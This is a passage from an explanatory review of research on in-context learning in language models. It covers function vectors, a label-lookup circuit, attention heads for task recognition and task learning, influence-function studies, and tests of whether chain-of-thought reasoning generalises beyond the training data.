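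effect of the head = p(correct | shuffled examples, output replaced) − p(correct | shuffled examples)

In GPT-J, the function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects. Adding this vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks such as naming opposites, capital cities and past tenses. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only items that the model got right with ten examples, so they measure how much few-shot ability the vector restored. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

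Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found little overlap between induction heads and the heads that produce function vectors, although function-vector heads also tend to behave somewhat like induction heads. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to work only at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer, and that they failed to make Gemma 3 models perform the tasks without examples.

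*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) relates task vectors to the Bayesian account, with the vector representing the hidden concept that the model infers from the examples. The paper reports that a vector usually gave higher accuracy when its next-token probabilities were closer to those the model produced when given the examples.

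These results support the argument that examples locate a task the model already knows. GPT-J had learned about opposites and capitals in training, and one vector was enough to make it use that knowledge. But tasks like these can't show what happens when the right answer depends on a pairing that exists only in the prompt.

### A lookup for invented labels

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn arbitrary labels. A prompt in their style could be:

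> The hotel lost our booking -> bar
>
> We laughed all evening -> foo
>
> The bus was late again ->

The answer is "bar", since "bar" marks complaints and "foo" marks pleasant events. The real prompts had up to twelve examples. In outline, the network stores two things at the first "bar" token, the token's identity and the class of the sentence before it, which is a complaint. At the final arrow, the network classifies the new sentence as a complaint too. Later heads find the label tokens that follow complaints and copy "bar".

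Gao and Gao measured the model's preference as a margin:

margin = log p(correct label) − log p(other label)

The margin is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and each additional 0.7 nats roughly doubles the odds of the correct label against the other one. To find out which parts of the network matter, the researchers built pairs of prompts whose tokens match except in one place. They ran both prompts and copied an internal vector from one run into the other, a technique called patching. If the patch moves the margin as far as the full change to the prompt does, the vector carries the difference between the two prompts.

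These are the main effects in Qwen3-4B. They come from different sets of prompts, so their sizes are not directly comparable:

| Change | Effect on margin (nats) | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Swap "foo" and "bar" in every example | −7.18 | – |
| Replace one example's sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | +0.08 with another sentence of the same class |
| Patch the two heads that represent the new sentence's class | −0.53 | Under 0.05 in size for random pairs |
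| Remove 20 heads that look up labels | −0.74 | +0.02 for 20 random heads |
| Remove 24 heads that oppose the latest label | +1.39 | +0.22 for 24 random heads |

**Storing the label and the class.** When the researchers swapped the two labels, 86% of the effect passed through the value vectors at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29. These vectors therefore store the label's identity, which later heads can copy. When the researchers changed a sentence instead, the key vectors at the same tokens and layers carried 2.35 nats of the 2.87-nat effect. The keys hold the sentence's class, so they determine which label tokens the later heads match.

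About twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the class into the label tokens. No single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect, and removing six of them had no more effect than removing six random heads, so the evidence supports a role only for the group as a whole.

Two attention heads represent the class of the new sentence. Patching them from a matched prompt whose new sentence belonged to the other class produced 40% of the full change. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, then match this class against the stored ones. Patching only twenty readers from a matched prompt with the classes flipped produced 60% of the difference between the two prompts.

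The attention that a reader pays to matching labels roughly follows a formula. Suppose that *n* of the *N* labels match, that a match scores *L* higher than a mismatch, and that *S* is the combined weight of everything else in the prompt. The share of attention on matching labels is then

m = n × e^L / [n × e^L + (N − n) + S]

For example, with *L* = 2 and *S* = 20, if six of twelve labels match, the head puts 63% of its attention on those six.

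Values fitted on prompts with twelve examples also predicted attention fairly well when each class had only one label token. They failed on prompts with eighteen examples, where over 90% of heads gave less attention to the matching labels than predicted. A head's total attention to matching labels stayed nearly constant as examples were added, so each matching label received less. This could be one reason additional examples eventually stop helping.

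Whether the reader heads copy a label after an arrow depends mainly on whether any label has already repeated in the prompt. With one example per class, the model gave the right label only about 20% of the time, compared with 60–80% for two and 96% for six. Sixteen heads in early layers detect repeats, and later heads gather this information into a signal at the final arrow. Without the signal, the reader heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, which carries no information about the label.

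In the formula, the first token's weight is part of *S*. If *S* rises from 20 to 400, the attention on matching labels falls from 63% to about 10%. To test the signal, Gao and Gao removed the repeat detectors and added the signal to prompts in which no label repeated. One reader's attention to the first token fell from 91% to 37%, and the margin rose to 0.58 nats above normal. When they blocked the signal from the readers' queries, only a quarter to a third of its effect disappeared. The rest must travel through parts they have not identified.

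**Opposing the latest label.** Reader heads pay more attention to recent labels, so the order of the examples could decide the answer. Twenty-four other heads oppose whichever label came last. Removing them roughly triples the margin on average, but the model then prefers the most recent label. This preference may be related to the strong effect of a late correct example in Ming Liu's tests.

### How complete the account is

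To check whether they had found enough of the network, Gao and Gao kept only the heads they had identified and replaced the output of all the others at the final arrow. With 79 heads, about 60% of the margin remained. With 189, or 16% of the model's heads, the margin was higher than in the full model, because the replacement also removed heads that worked against the answer. The result depended heavily on what they used as the replacement. When they used averages from ordinary text, the identified heads did no better than random ones.

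The three models follow the same overall procedure but differ in the details. Changing one example's sentence moved the margin by 2.87 nats in Qwen, 0.33 in SmolLM3-3B and 0.23 in Llama-3.2-3B, although the sets of prompts differed in size. When no label repeated, Llama still produced a label 67% of the time, compared with 10% for Qwen. Removing the repeat detectors changed the answers as predicted only in Qwen.

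The procedure also persists after instruction tuning. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, the 189 heads found in the base model preserved 79% of the part of the margin that depended on the examples, while 189 randomly chosen heads preserved none.

### Does the lookup count as learning?

Swapping "foo" and "bar", like flipping labels, changes only the pairing, so a model that only recognized the task would give the same answer as before. Instead, the margin moved by more than 7 nats. An association from pretraining can't explain this either, because the model followed whichever assignment the prompt used. So the strong claim that examples only locate learned tasks is false for this task.

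The small transformer that Gao and Gao trained from scratch gives clearer evidence for the same point. They drew new labels for every training prompt, so the weights could not store what any label meant. The model still learned to answer correctly, with a margin of about 10 nats.

A defender of the claim can reply that pretraining had already taught the model to distinguish complaints from compliments and to look up labels. On this view, the examples only led the model to use these abilities and supplied the label for each category.

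Several results support this reply. Saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 show that the model learned to copy a repeated label first and to look up a label by class last. The 7-billion-parameter model could do the lookup by 630 billion training tokens, but the 1-billion-parameter model never learned it.

The network must also already contain the classes. The models never learned labels for features such as word parity or the third letter of a word, however many examples the prompt contained. Gao and Gao could not find these features in a simple form inside the network. When they wrote the missing class information into the network by hand, accuracy on one such task rose from 50% to 71%, so the network could do the lookup but could not create the class it needed from the examples.

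Whether filling in the blanks counts as learning depends partly on the definition. It counts under Pan and colleagues' definition, since the model uses the pairing of questions and answers. But nothing here suggests that examples can give a model a distinction or an operation it can't already represent, which a few solved problems would have to do to teach it arithmetic.

A lookup could also explain how a model can label new cases well without being able to state the rule. Liu, Wan and Liu found this gap in larger instruction-tuned models, and letting the models reason first did not reliably close it. Training the models to state rules and predict labels improved the stated rules without making the predictions worse. Liu, Wan and Liu did not look inside the models, so the connection with Gao and Gao's circuit is only a possibility.

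### Heads for recognition and heads for learning

If recognition and learning are separate processes, researchers should be able to damage one and leave the other mostly intact. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue did this on seven classification datasets with eight examples per prompt. Most of their reported results are for Llama-3-8B.

They scored each head by its output *a*. Every label *y* has a vector *w_y* that the model uses to calculate its probability. The recognition score is the length of the part of *a* that lies in the space of the label vectors. The learning score measures how far the head favours the correct label over the wrong ones:

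learning score = average over wrong labels of a · (w_correct − w_wrong) / recognition score

In a sentiment task, an attention head that makes both "positive" and "negative" more likely scores high on recognition but low on learning, while a head that makes only the correct label more likely scores high on learning.

The researchers then removed the top 3% of each kind of head. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the prompt's labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but the model still usually answered with one of the labels. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, leaving no mapping to learn, removing the learning heads made little difference.

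By contrast, when arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1" replaced the labels, removing the recognition heads had little effect on accuracy, while removing the learning heads still lowered it. The recognition heads may therefore depend on the original labels rather than adapt to any new set.

Adding the recognition heads' output to prompts without examples raised accuracy to the few-shot level, while adding the learning heads' output helped less. So on these classification tasks, the model did badly without examples mainly because it had not recognised which answers were possible. This strongly supports the context argument for tasks where the model had already learned what the labels meant.

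The two accounts don't fully agree. Yang, Cho and Inoue found that induction heads overlap mostly with recognition heads, whereas Gao and Gao describe their readers as induction heads that match on class and pick out the correct label. In Gao and Gao's tests on Llama, the heads that scored highest on a standard induction test hindered the lookup, so a head's resemblance to an induction head is evidently a poor guide to its role.

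### How several examples combine

Entang Wang, Yiwei Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, broke a prompt's function vector down into contributions from single examples. For each example *i*, they blocked the last token's attention to all the other examples and recorded the resulting vector *vᵢ*. They then fitted the vector for the whole prompt as a weighted sum:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

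The fit explained at least 87.5% of the variation in their main results on Gemma-2-2B. Adding the reconstructed vector to a prompt without examples also recovered most of the accuracy that the original vector gave. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had proposed a similar idea as a conjecture.

The weights depend on how informative each example is. In a past-tense task, "cut" paired with "cut" is ambiguous because the task could be to copy the word, while "go" paired with "went" rules out copying. When three of ten examples were clear, the function-vector heads gave those three 32% of their attention if the examples could not influence one another and 61% if they could. The ambiguous examples helped the network less but did not stop it from finding the task.

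A Bayesian learner would also give little weight to an example that fits two tasks equally well. But the experiment did not test whether the weights match Bayes' rule. On prompts without ambiguous examples, the heads mostly gave more weight to recent examples.

These heads also seem to select examples differently from Gao and Gao's readers. The readers favour examples of the same class as the new sentence, while the function-vector heads favour examples that make the task clear. The tasks may explain the difference, because choosing between "foo" and "bar" requires finding the matching class, while putting a verb into the past tense requires only identifying the operation.

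### From labels to worked solutions

Most of these findings concern answers of a single word or token. Gao and Gao exclude long-form tasks from their account, and Entang Wang and colleagues say that compositional reasoning, which requires a model to combine several steps, remains a challenge.

Yang, Cho and Inoue also had models write short positive or negative film reviews, which another language model rated. Adding the output of the learning heads helped much more than adding that of the recognition heads, the reverse of the result for classification. The researchers point out that a review has no fixed set of possible answers to recognise. What limits a model without examples may therefore change with the kind of answer, so we can't assume that the result for one-word labels also holds for worked solutions.

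*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* also cites a 2024 study by Cabannes and colleagues that examined attention heads in chain-of-thought reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues' steering experiments also provide causal evidence about multi-step reasoning, but they tested what reinforcement learning adds, not how a model uses solved examples.

A label lookup would not fully explain how the model solves the library cart problem. Heads that copy from the demonstrations could help produce "The answer is", because the phrase appears in both solutions. But the model has to calculate 33, the number of books left after the clerk shelves 15, and the final 45, because neither number appears in the prompt.

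## What the evidence says about pattern completion

Some researchers would describe even a correctly worked answer to the library cart problem as pattern completion. People use that term in at least three senses, and whether it is a reason to doubt that the model reasons depends on which sense they mean.

### Recall, learned procedures and new rules

The simplest form of pattern completion is recall, in which a model repeats a string it saw in training. It can complete "7 × 8 =" with 56 without multiplying, because those characters appear together on many web pages.

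A model can also run a learned procedure on new inputs. The sum 48,170,352 + 25,961,874 = 74,132,226 has probably never appeared on a web page. There are about 8.1 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers, over 1,000 times the number of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining, so a model that could add any such pair would need some method for adding.

The most demanding kind is extending a rule that the model first meets in the prompt:

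> 2 ★ 3 = 7, 4 ★ 5 = 21, 3 ★ 6 = 19, 5 ★ 7 =

The star has no fixed meaning, so the model has to work out from the solved cases that it stands for "multiply, then add one", which gives 36. But both operations are familiar, so it is again hard to tell whether the model learned the task or recognised it.

Changing a test in different ways can show whether a model is recalling answers, applying a learned procedure, or picking up the rule from the prompt. A model that relies on recall fails when the numbers are new, but one that has learned the procedure can still solve the problem. When the rule is new, the learned procedure no longer works, and the model succeeds only if it can pick up the rule from the prompt.

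### From "most probable" to "does not reason"

The case against reasoning usually goes roughly like this:

1. A language model produces text that is probable given its training data.
2. A good few-shot prompt makes the correct answer the most probable continuation.
3. So the model gives the correct answer because it is the most probable continuation.
4. So the model is completing a pattern, not reasoning.

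Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives a careful version of this argument. When we prompt a model with "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore", Shanahan says, we aren't telling it to make a deduction. We are asking which words are likely to come next in human text. Shanahan also rejects the idea that few-shot prompts teach a model to reason, and compares them to this one:

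> brink, brank -> brunk
>
> spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy
>
> crick, crack ->

The likely continuation is "cruck", because human writing contains many series that repeat a pattern. In Shanahan's view, worked solutions turn a reasoning problem into the same kind of pattern-completion task.

There is good evidence that this ability comes from such series. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) searched pretraining text for pairs of phrases with similar templates, where training on one phrase improved predictions of the other. Removing these pairs lowered few-shot accuracy by 51%, while removing random text lowered it by 2%.

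Shanahan mainly worries about whether we can trust the result. A theorem prover's conclusions are reliable because each step of its computation is a valid inference. A model that continues a series of valid arguments will often write another valid one, but it is not guaranteed to.

This is weaker than the fourth step above, which Shanahan does not take. *Talking About Large Language Models* says it is harder to settle whether models reason than whether they have beliefs, because a valid deduction doesn't depend on what its words refer to. It also accepts that models solve problems that were not in their training data, which they couldn't do by cutting and pasting. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) later rejected the reading that a model is "just" a next-token predictor, and said it would have been better to write that tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction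 than "reduced to" it.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because the probability of an output doesn't determine how it was produced. The most probable total for a careful accountant to write at the bottom of a column is the correct one, and the accountant gets it by adding. For a sum that no one has written down before, the model still has to work out which continuation is probable, and that may take as much computation as solving the problem. The Bayesian model of few-shot prompts has the same gap, since it explains why a worked solution comes next but not how the language model gets to 45.

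Correct answers alone can't show whether a model computes an answer or looks it up. Millière and Buckner discuss Blockhead, an imaginary machine described by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981, which converses like a person by looking up replies that a huge team has written in advance. Most philosophers deny that Blockhead is intelligent, yet it could produce the same text as a machine that really adds. Millière and Buckner therefore suggest treating lookup as the null hypothesis and seeing whether the evidence refutes it.

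Shanahan likewise says that fully trusting a model's arguments would require finding a mechanism inside it that follows logic. The label-lookup circuit is a mechanism found inside a model, but it chooses labels rather than making deductions.

### Which training documents matter

If a model answers arithmetic questions by recall, its answers should depend on training documents that contain them. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line between two points.

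Retraining the model without each document in turn would show which ones matter, but it would be far too expensive. Ruis and colleagues instead estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence of document *x* = ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ (−∇L(x, θ))

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *f* is the log-probability of the model's answer and *L* is the model's loss on the document. −∇L is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights, and ∇f shows whether that push makes the answer more probable. The matrix *H* corrects for how sharply the loss curves. The researchers calculated this score for 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, and used it to rank the documents for each question.

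For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. Even in those few cases, separate documents each contained the result of one step.

The influential documents often contained a method. For the slope questions, explanations or code showing how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others. This correlation was mostly absent for control questions that had similar wording but nothing to work out, although some of the correlation came from the layout of the steps.

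This is good evidence against recall and for learned procedures, at least in easy mathematics, but its strength varies by task. An answer can't be influential if the sampled documents don't contain it. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents that contained the result of a step but had not ranked in the top 500. For the slopes and linear equations, they found such documents for only three steps, so the answers to these tasks may have been missing from the top 500 because the sample didn't contain them.

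The study is also better evidence about solving problems than about using examples, because its prompts contained no demonstrations. The completions came from instruction-tuned versions of the models, though the document calculations used the base versions. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) supports the same conclusion with an intervention. Its models trained first on abstract procedural data and then on language, code or mathematics, and the first stage improved the later pretraining in several domains.

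Recall still plays a part in some few-shot results. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) found that adding examples usually made models reproduce more memorised training data. Most of this increase came from the example texts, even without their labels. When examples improved performance, the improvement correlated very strongly with the amount of memorised text.

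A correlation doesn't show that recall produced the correct answers. But examples from the same benchmark as the question may set the context so specifically that the model continues with that benchmark's own text.

### Rules learned from the prompt

Tests of rule learning need tasks where ordinary knowledge is of little use. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) used nine tasks with artificial data, such as checking a path through a maze or deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 0s. Each prompt held between 0 and 100 examples. All four models, including GPT-4o, were chat or instruction-tuned, so the results apply to base models only indirectly.

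The table shows the best average accuracy across models on four of the tasks, and the best accuracy among three simple methods, including a decision tree, trained on a separate set of 2,000 examples. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a perfect score is 95%, and guessing would give about 50%.

| Task | Language models (%) | Simple method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 87 |
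| Is the number of 0s even? | 80 | 95 |
| Do these operations produce this stack of symbols? | 73 | 72 |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 61 | 72 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, which were given at most a twentieth as many examples. Their accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful in a typical prompt for worked solutions. A ninth task required them to calculate a vending machine's final balance instead of answering yes or no. Their average accuracy on it was 16% at best and hardly improved with more examples.

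Some of the gains must have come from the examples themselves. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words but kept the examples intact, accuracy started low but approached that of the normal prompts as examples were added. In one maze task, prompts with no instructions scored 9% with two examples and 77% with 100.

The size of that rise is misleading, however. The initial 9% is far below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no task, largely because responses in the wrong format counted as errors. Only the difference between 50% and 77% could reflect learning a rule.

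GPT-4o's average accuracy was at least as high when every example in the prompt had a negative label. A model that learned the rule by comparing positive and negative cases should have done worse, so GPT-4o may not have learned it that way.

De Wynter also tested the models on inputs increasingly unlike the examples. Accuracy fell slightly on average, though the decline varied widely between tasks and models. The fitted decline was over three times as steep for chain-of-thought prompts as for plain examples. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is real learning but fragile, because it adapts to the particular examples instead of finding the general rule.

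That conclusion depends on a strict definition of learning, which requires error to stay low whatever distribution the new cases come from. Textbook definitions usually allow the training and test cases to come from the same distribution. Most of the simple methods would fail the strict test too, since they got worse on shifted inputs in every task except counting 0s.

Other tests with unfamiliar rules also show real but weak learning. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) randomly generated simple artificial languages, each recognisable by a machine with only three internal states. Language models learned something from the examples but did worse than n-gram models, which only match short runs of symbols.

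*Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) provides evidence from the Pythia family of base models. These models could continue patterns built from random sequences of tokens, so they were not just repeating training text. But they did worse when the patterns used rarer tokens, and rarity shouldn't affect a fully general procedure for continuing patterns.

### Chain of thought outside the training data

A model that writes out the steps of a solution may be imitating such steps rather than running a procedure. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined this by training models from scratch on letter-string puzzles. The "rotate" operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The "shift" operation moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each puzzle applies two operations in a row, and the model writes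 the intermediate string before its answer.

On the combinations they had seen in training, the models were right every time. New combinations of the same two operations gave these results:

| Training combinations | Test combination | Steps correct (%) | Answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except shift, shift | Shift, shift | 100 | 0.01 |
| All except rotate, rotate | Rotate, rotate | 100 | 0.01 |
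| Rotate, shift | Shift, rotate | 0 | 100 |
| Shift, rotate | Rotate, shift | 0 | 100 |

These models seem to have learned whole sequences of steps. If they had learned "shift" as a separate procedure, they could have applied it twice. In the last two rows, they wrote the steps in the order used in training, and the answer was right only because both orders give the same string. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

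Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning works only near the training distribution, and support this with a theorem. If the loss on any problem is between 0 and *B*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and Δ measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1.

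The theorem is consistent with failure on unfamiliar problems but doesn't predict it. When Δ is at least one half, the theorem's upper bound on the loss is at least *B*, which the loss can never exceed. Δ is 1 for sums that never occur in training, but a model that had learned to add would still get them right.

Goedecke objects in a blog post that the puzzles leave out what makes reasoning difficult. Each step allows only one action, so the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon a bad one. Goedecke also considers the model too small. That objection is weaker, because Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends in models of up to 3 billion parameters that they trained from scratch, and in two models they fine-tuned, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters.

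The narrow training data seem a bigger limitation. A model trained on only a few combinations of two operations has little need to learn them separately, whereas a base model's training data include addition in bills, recipes, code and homework. The failure was also easy to repair, since adding the missing combination as about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data was enough for the model to generalise quickly.

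There is also evidence that transformers can solve problems with more steps than those they trained on. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on problems of at most four steps generalised to problems of up to eleven. But it learned from rewards for correct answers, so this doesn't show that next-token training would have the same result.

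These experiments show that a correct-looking chain of thought doesn't prove that a model has learned each step as a reusable procedure. However, none of them gave demonstrations to a pretrained base model.

### Answers that are improbable as text

Next-token training could also affect how well a model carries out a procedure it does know. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models would be more accurate when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, in which each letter has been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding method is the same whether the message is ordinary or strange.

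The prediction held for several models. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it still held for o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The model decoded 92% of the most probable messages correctly but only 47% of the least probable ones. It showed the same tendency in three other tasks, including reversing a list of words. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

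The model must still have used the cipher to some extent to score 47%, because recall or guesswork would almost never produce an improbable message exactly.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how decoding and probability could combine. Suppose that a model's imperfect decoding favours the right message over a rival by 5 to 1. If the right message is also ten times as probable as the rival, the combined odds are 50 to 1, and the model is right 98% of the time. If it is one-tenth as probable, the same decoding gives odds of 1 to 2, and the model is right 33% of the time.

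Task familiarity affected o1-preview less than earlier models. It did about equally well on common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the first letters of words, and on rare versions, such as using the second letters. On harder problems, though, it did better on the common version. For example, when every word in a list began with *i*, it was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

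Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these effects may now be smaller. But there is no obvious reason to expect them to disappear in base models, which have only been trained to predict the next token. A test of arithmetic or logic should therefore include some problems whose correct answers would be unlikely in ordinary text.

### What a failure or a success can show

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey many cases where models reason badly. They report that researchers attribute some of these cases to next-token training, which favours completing patterns over deliberate reasoning. They also separate outright failures from successes that disappear after a small change to the question.

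Their definition of a failure includes responses that aren't relevant to the context. By that standard, a base model that answers a bare question with problem 2 of a worksheet has failed at reasoning, although it may never have attempted any. The inference from a score to an ability needs different controls depending on what the model did:

| Observation | Another explanation | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
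| The model fails on bare questions | It rarely attempts a solution | Count attempts separately, and try other templates, openings and examples |
| It fails with every prompt tried | Correct solutions are rare, or no one has found the right prompt | Sample many responses, and test each step separately |
| It succeeds with examples | It recalls the test | Write new problems, including some with improbable answers |
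| It follows a new rule | It copies the answer from a similar example | Compare it with a simple copying program, and use inputs unlike the examples |

A single success under a fair prompt can prove that a model had an ability, while failures can only make that less likely. GPT-3 scored 9.3% on five-digit addition even with examples that made the format clear, which is much better evidence of a missing skill than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's near-zero scores without examples.

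Showing that examples improved the reasoning itself takes more care. Suppose a model attempts 25 of 100 problems without examples and solves 20 of them. With examples, it attempts all 100 and solves 60. Its accuracy on attempted problems has fallen from 80% to 60%, but this doesn't show that the examples made it worse at mathematics, because the 25 problems it attempted at first may have been the easiest. If it also solves 20 of those 25 with examples, the quality of its solutions hasn't changed.

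Removing unreadable responses from the scores can mislead in the same way. When de Wynter removed them, it became hard to see that chain-of-thought prompts performed worse on unfamiliar inputs.

A better control is to make the model attempt every problem under both prompts, for instance by prefilling the response. The experiments with "Okay" and "Alright" included this comparison, although their purpose was to test the openings. When an effective opening had already started the model on a solution, adding four worked examples lowered the MATH-500 score by about 10 points for Olmo-3-7B and 4 for Qwen3-14B. This control isn't available for Llama-3.1-8B, because none of the openings tested worked for it.
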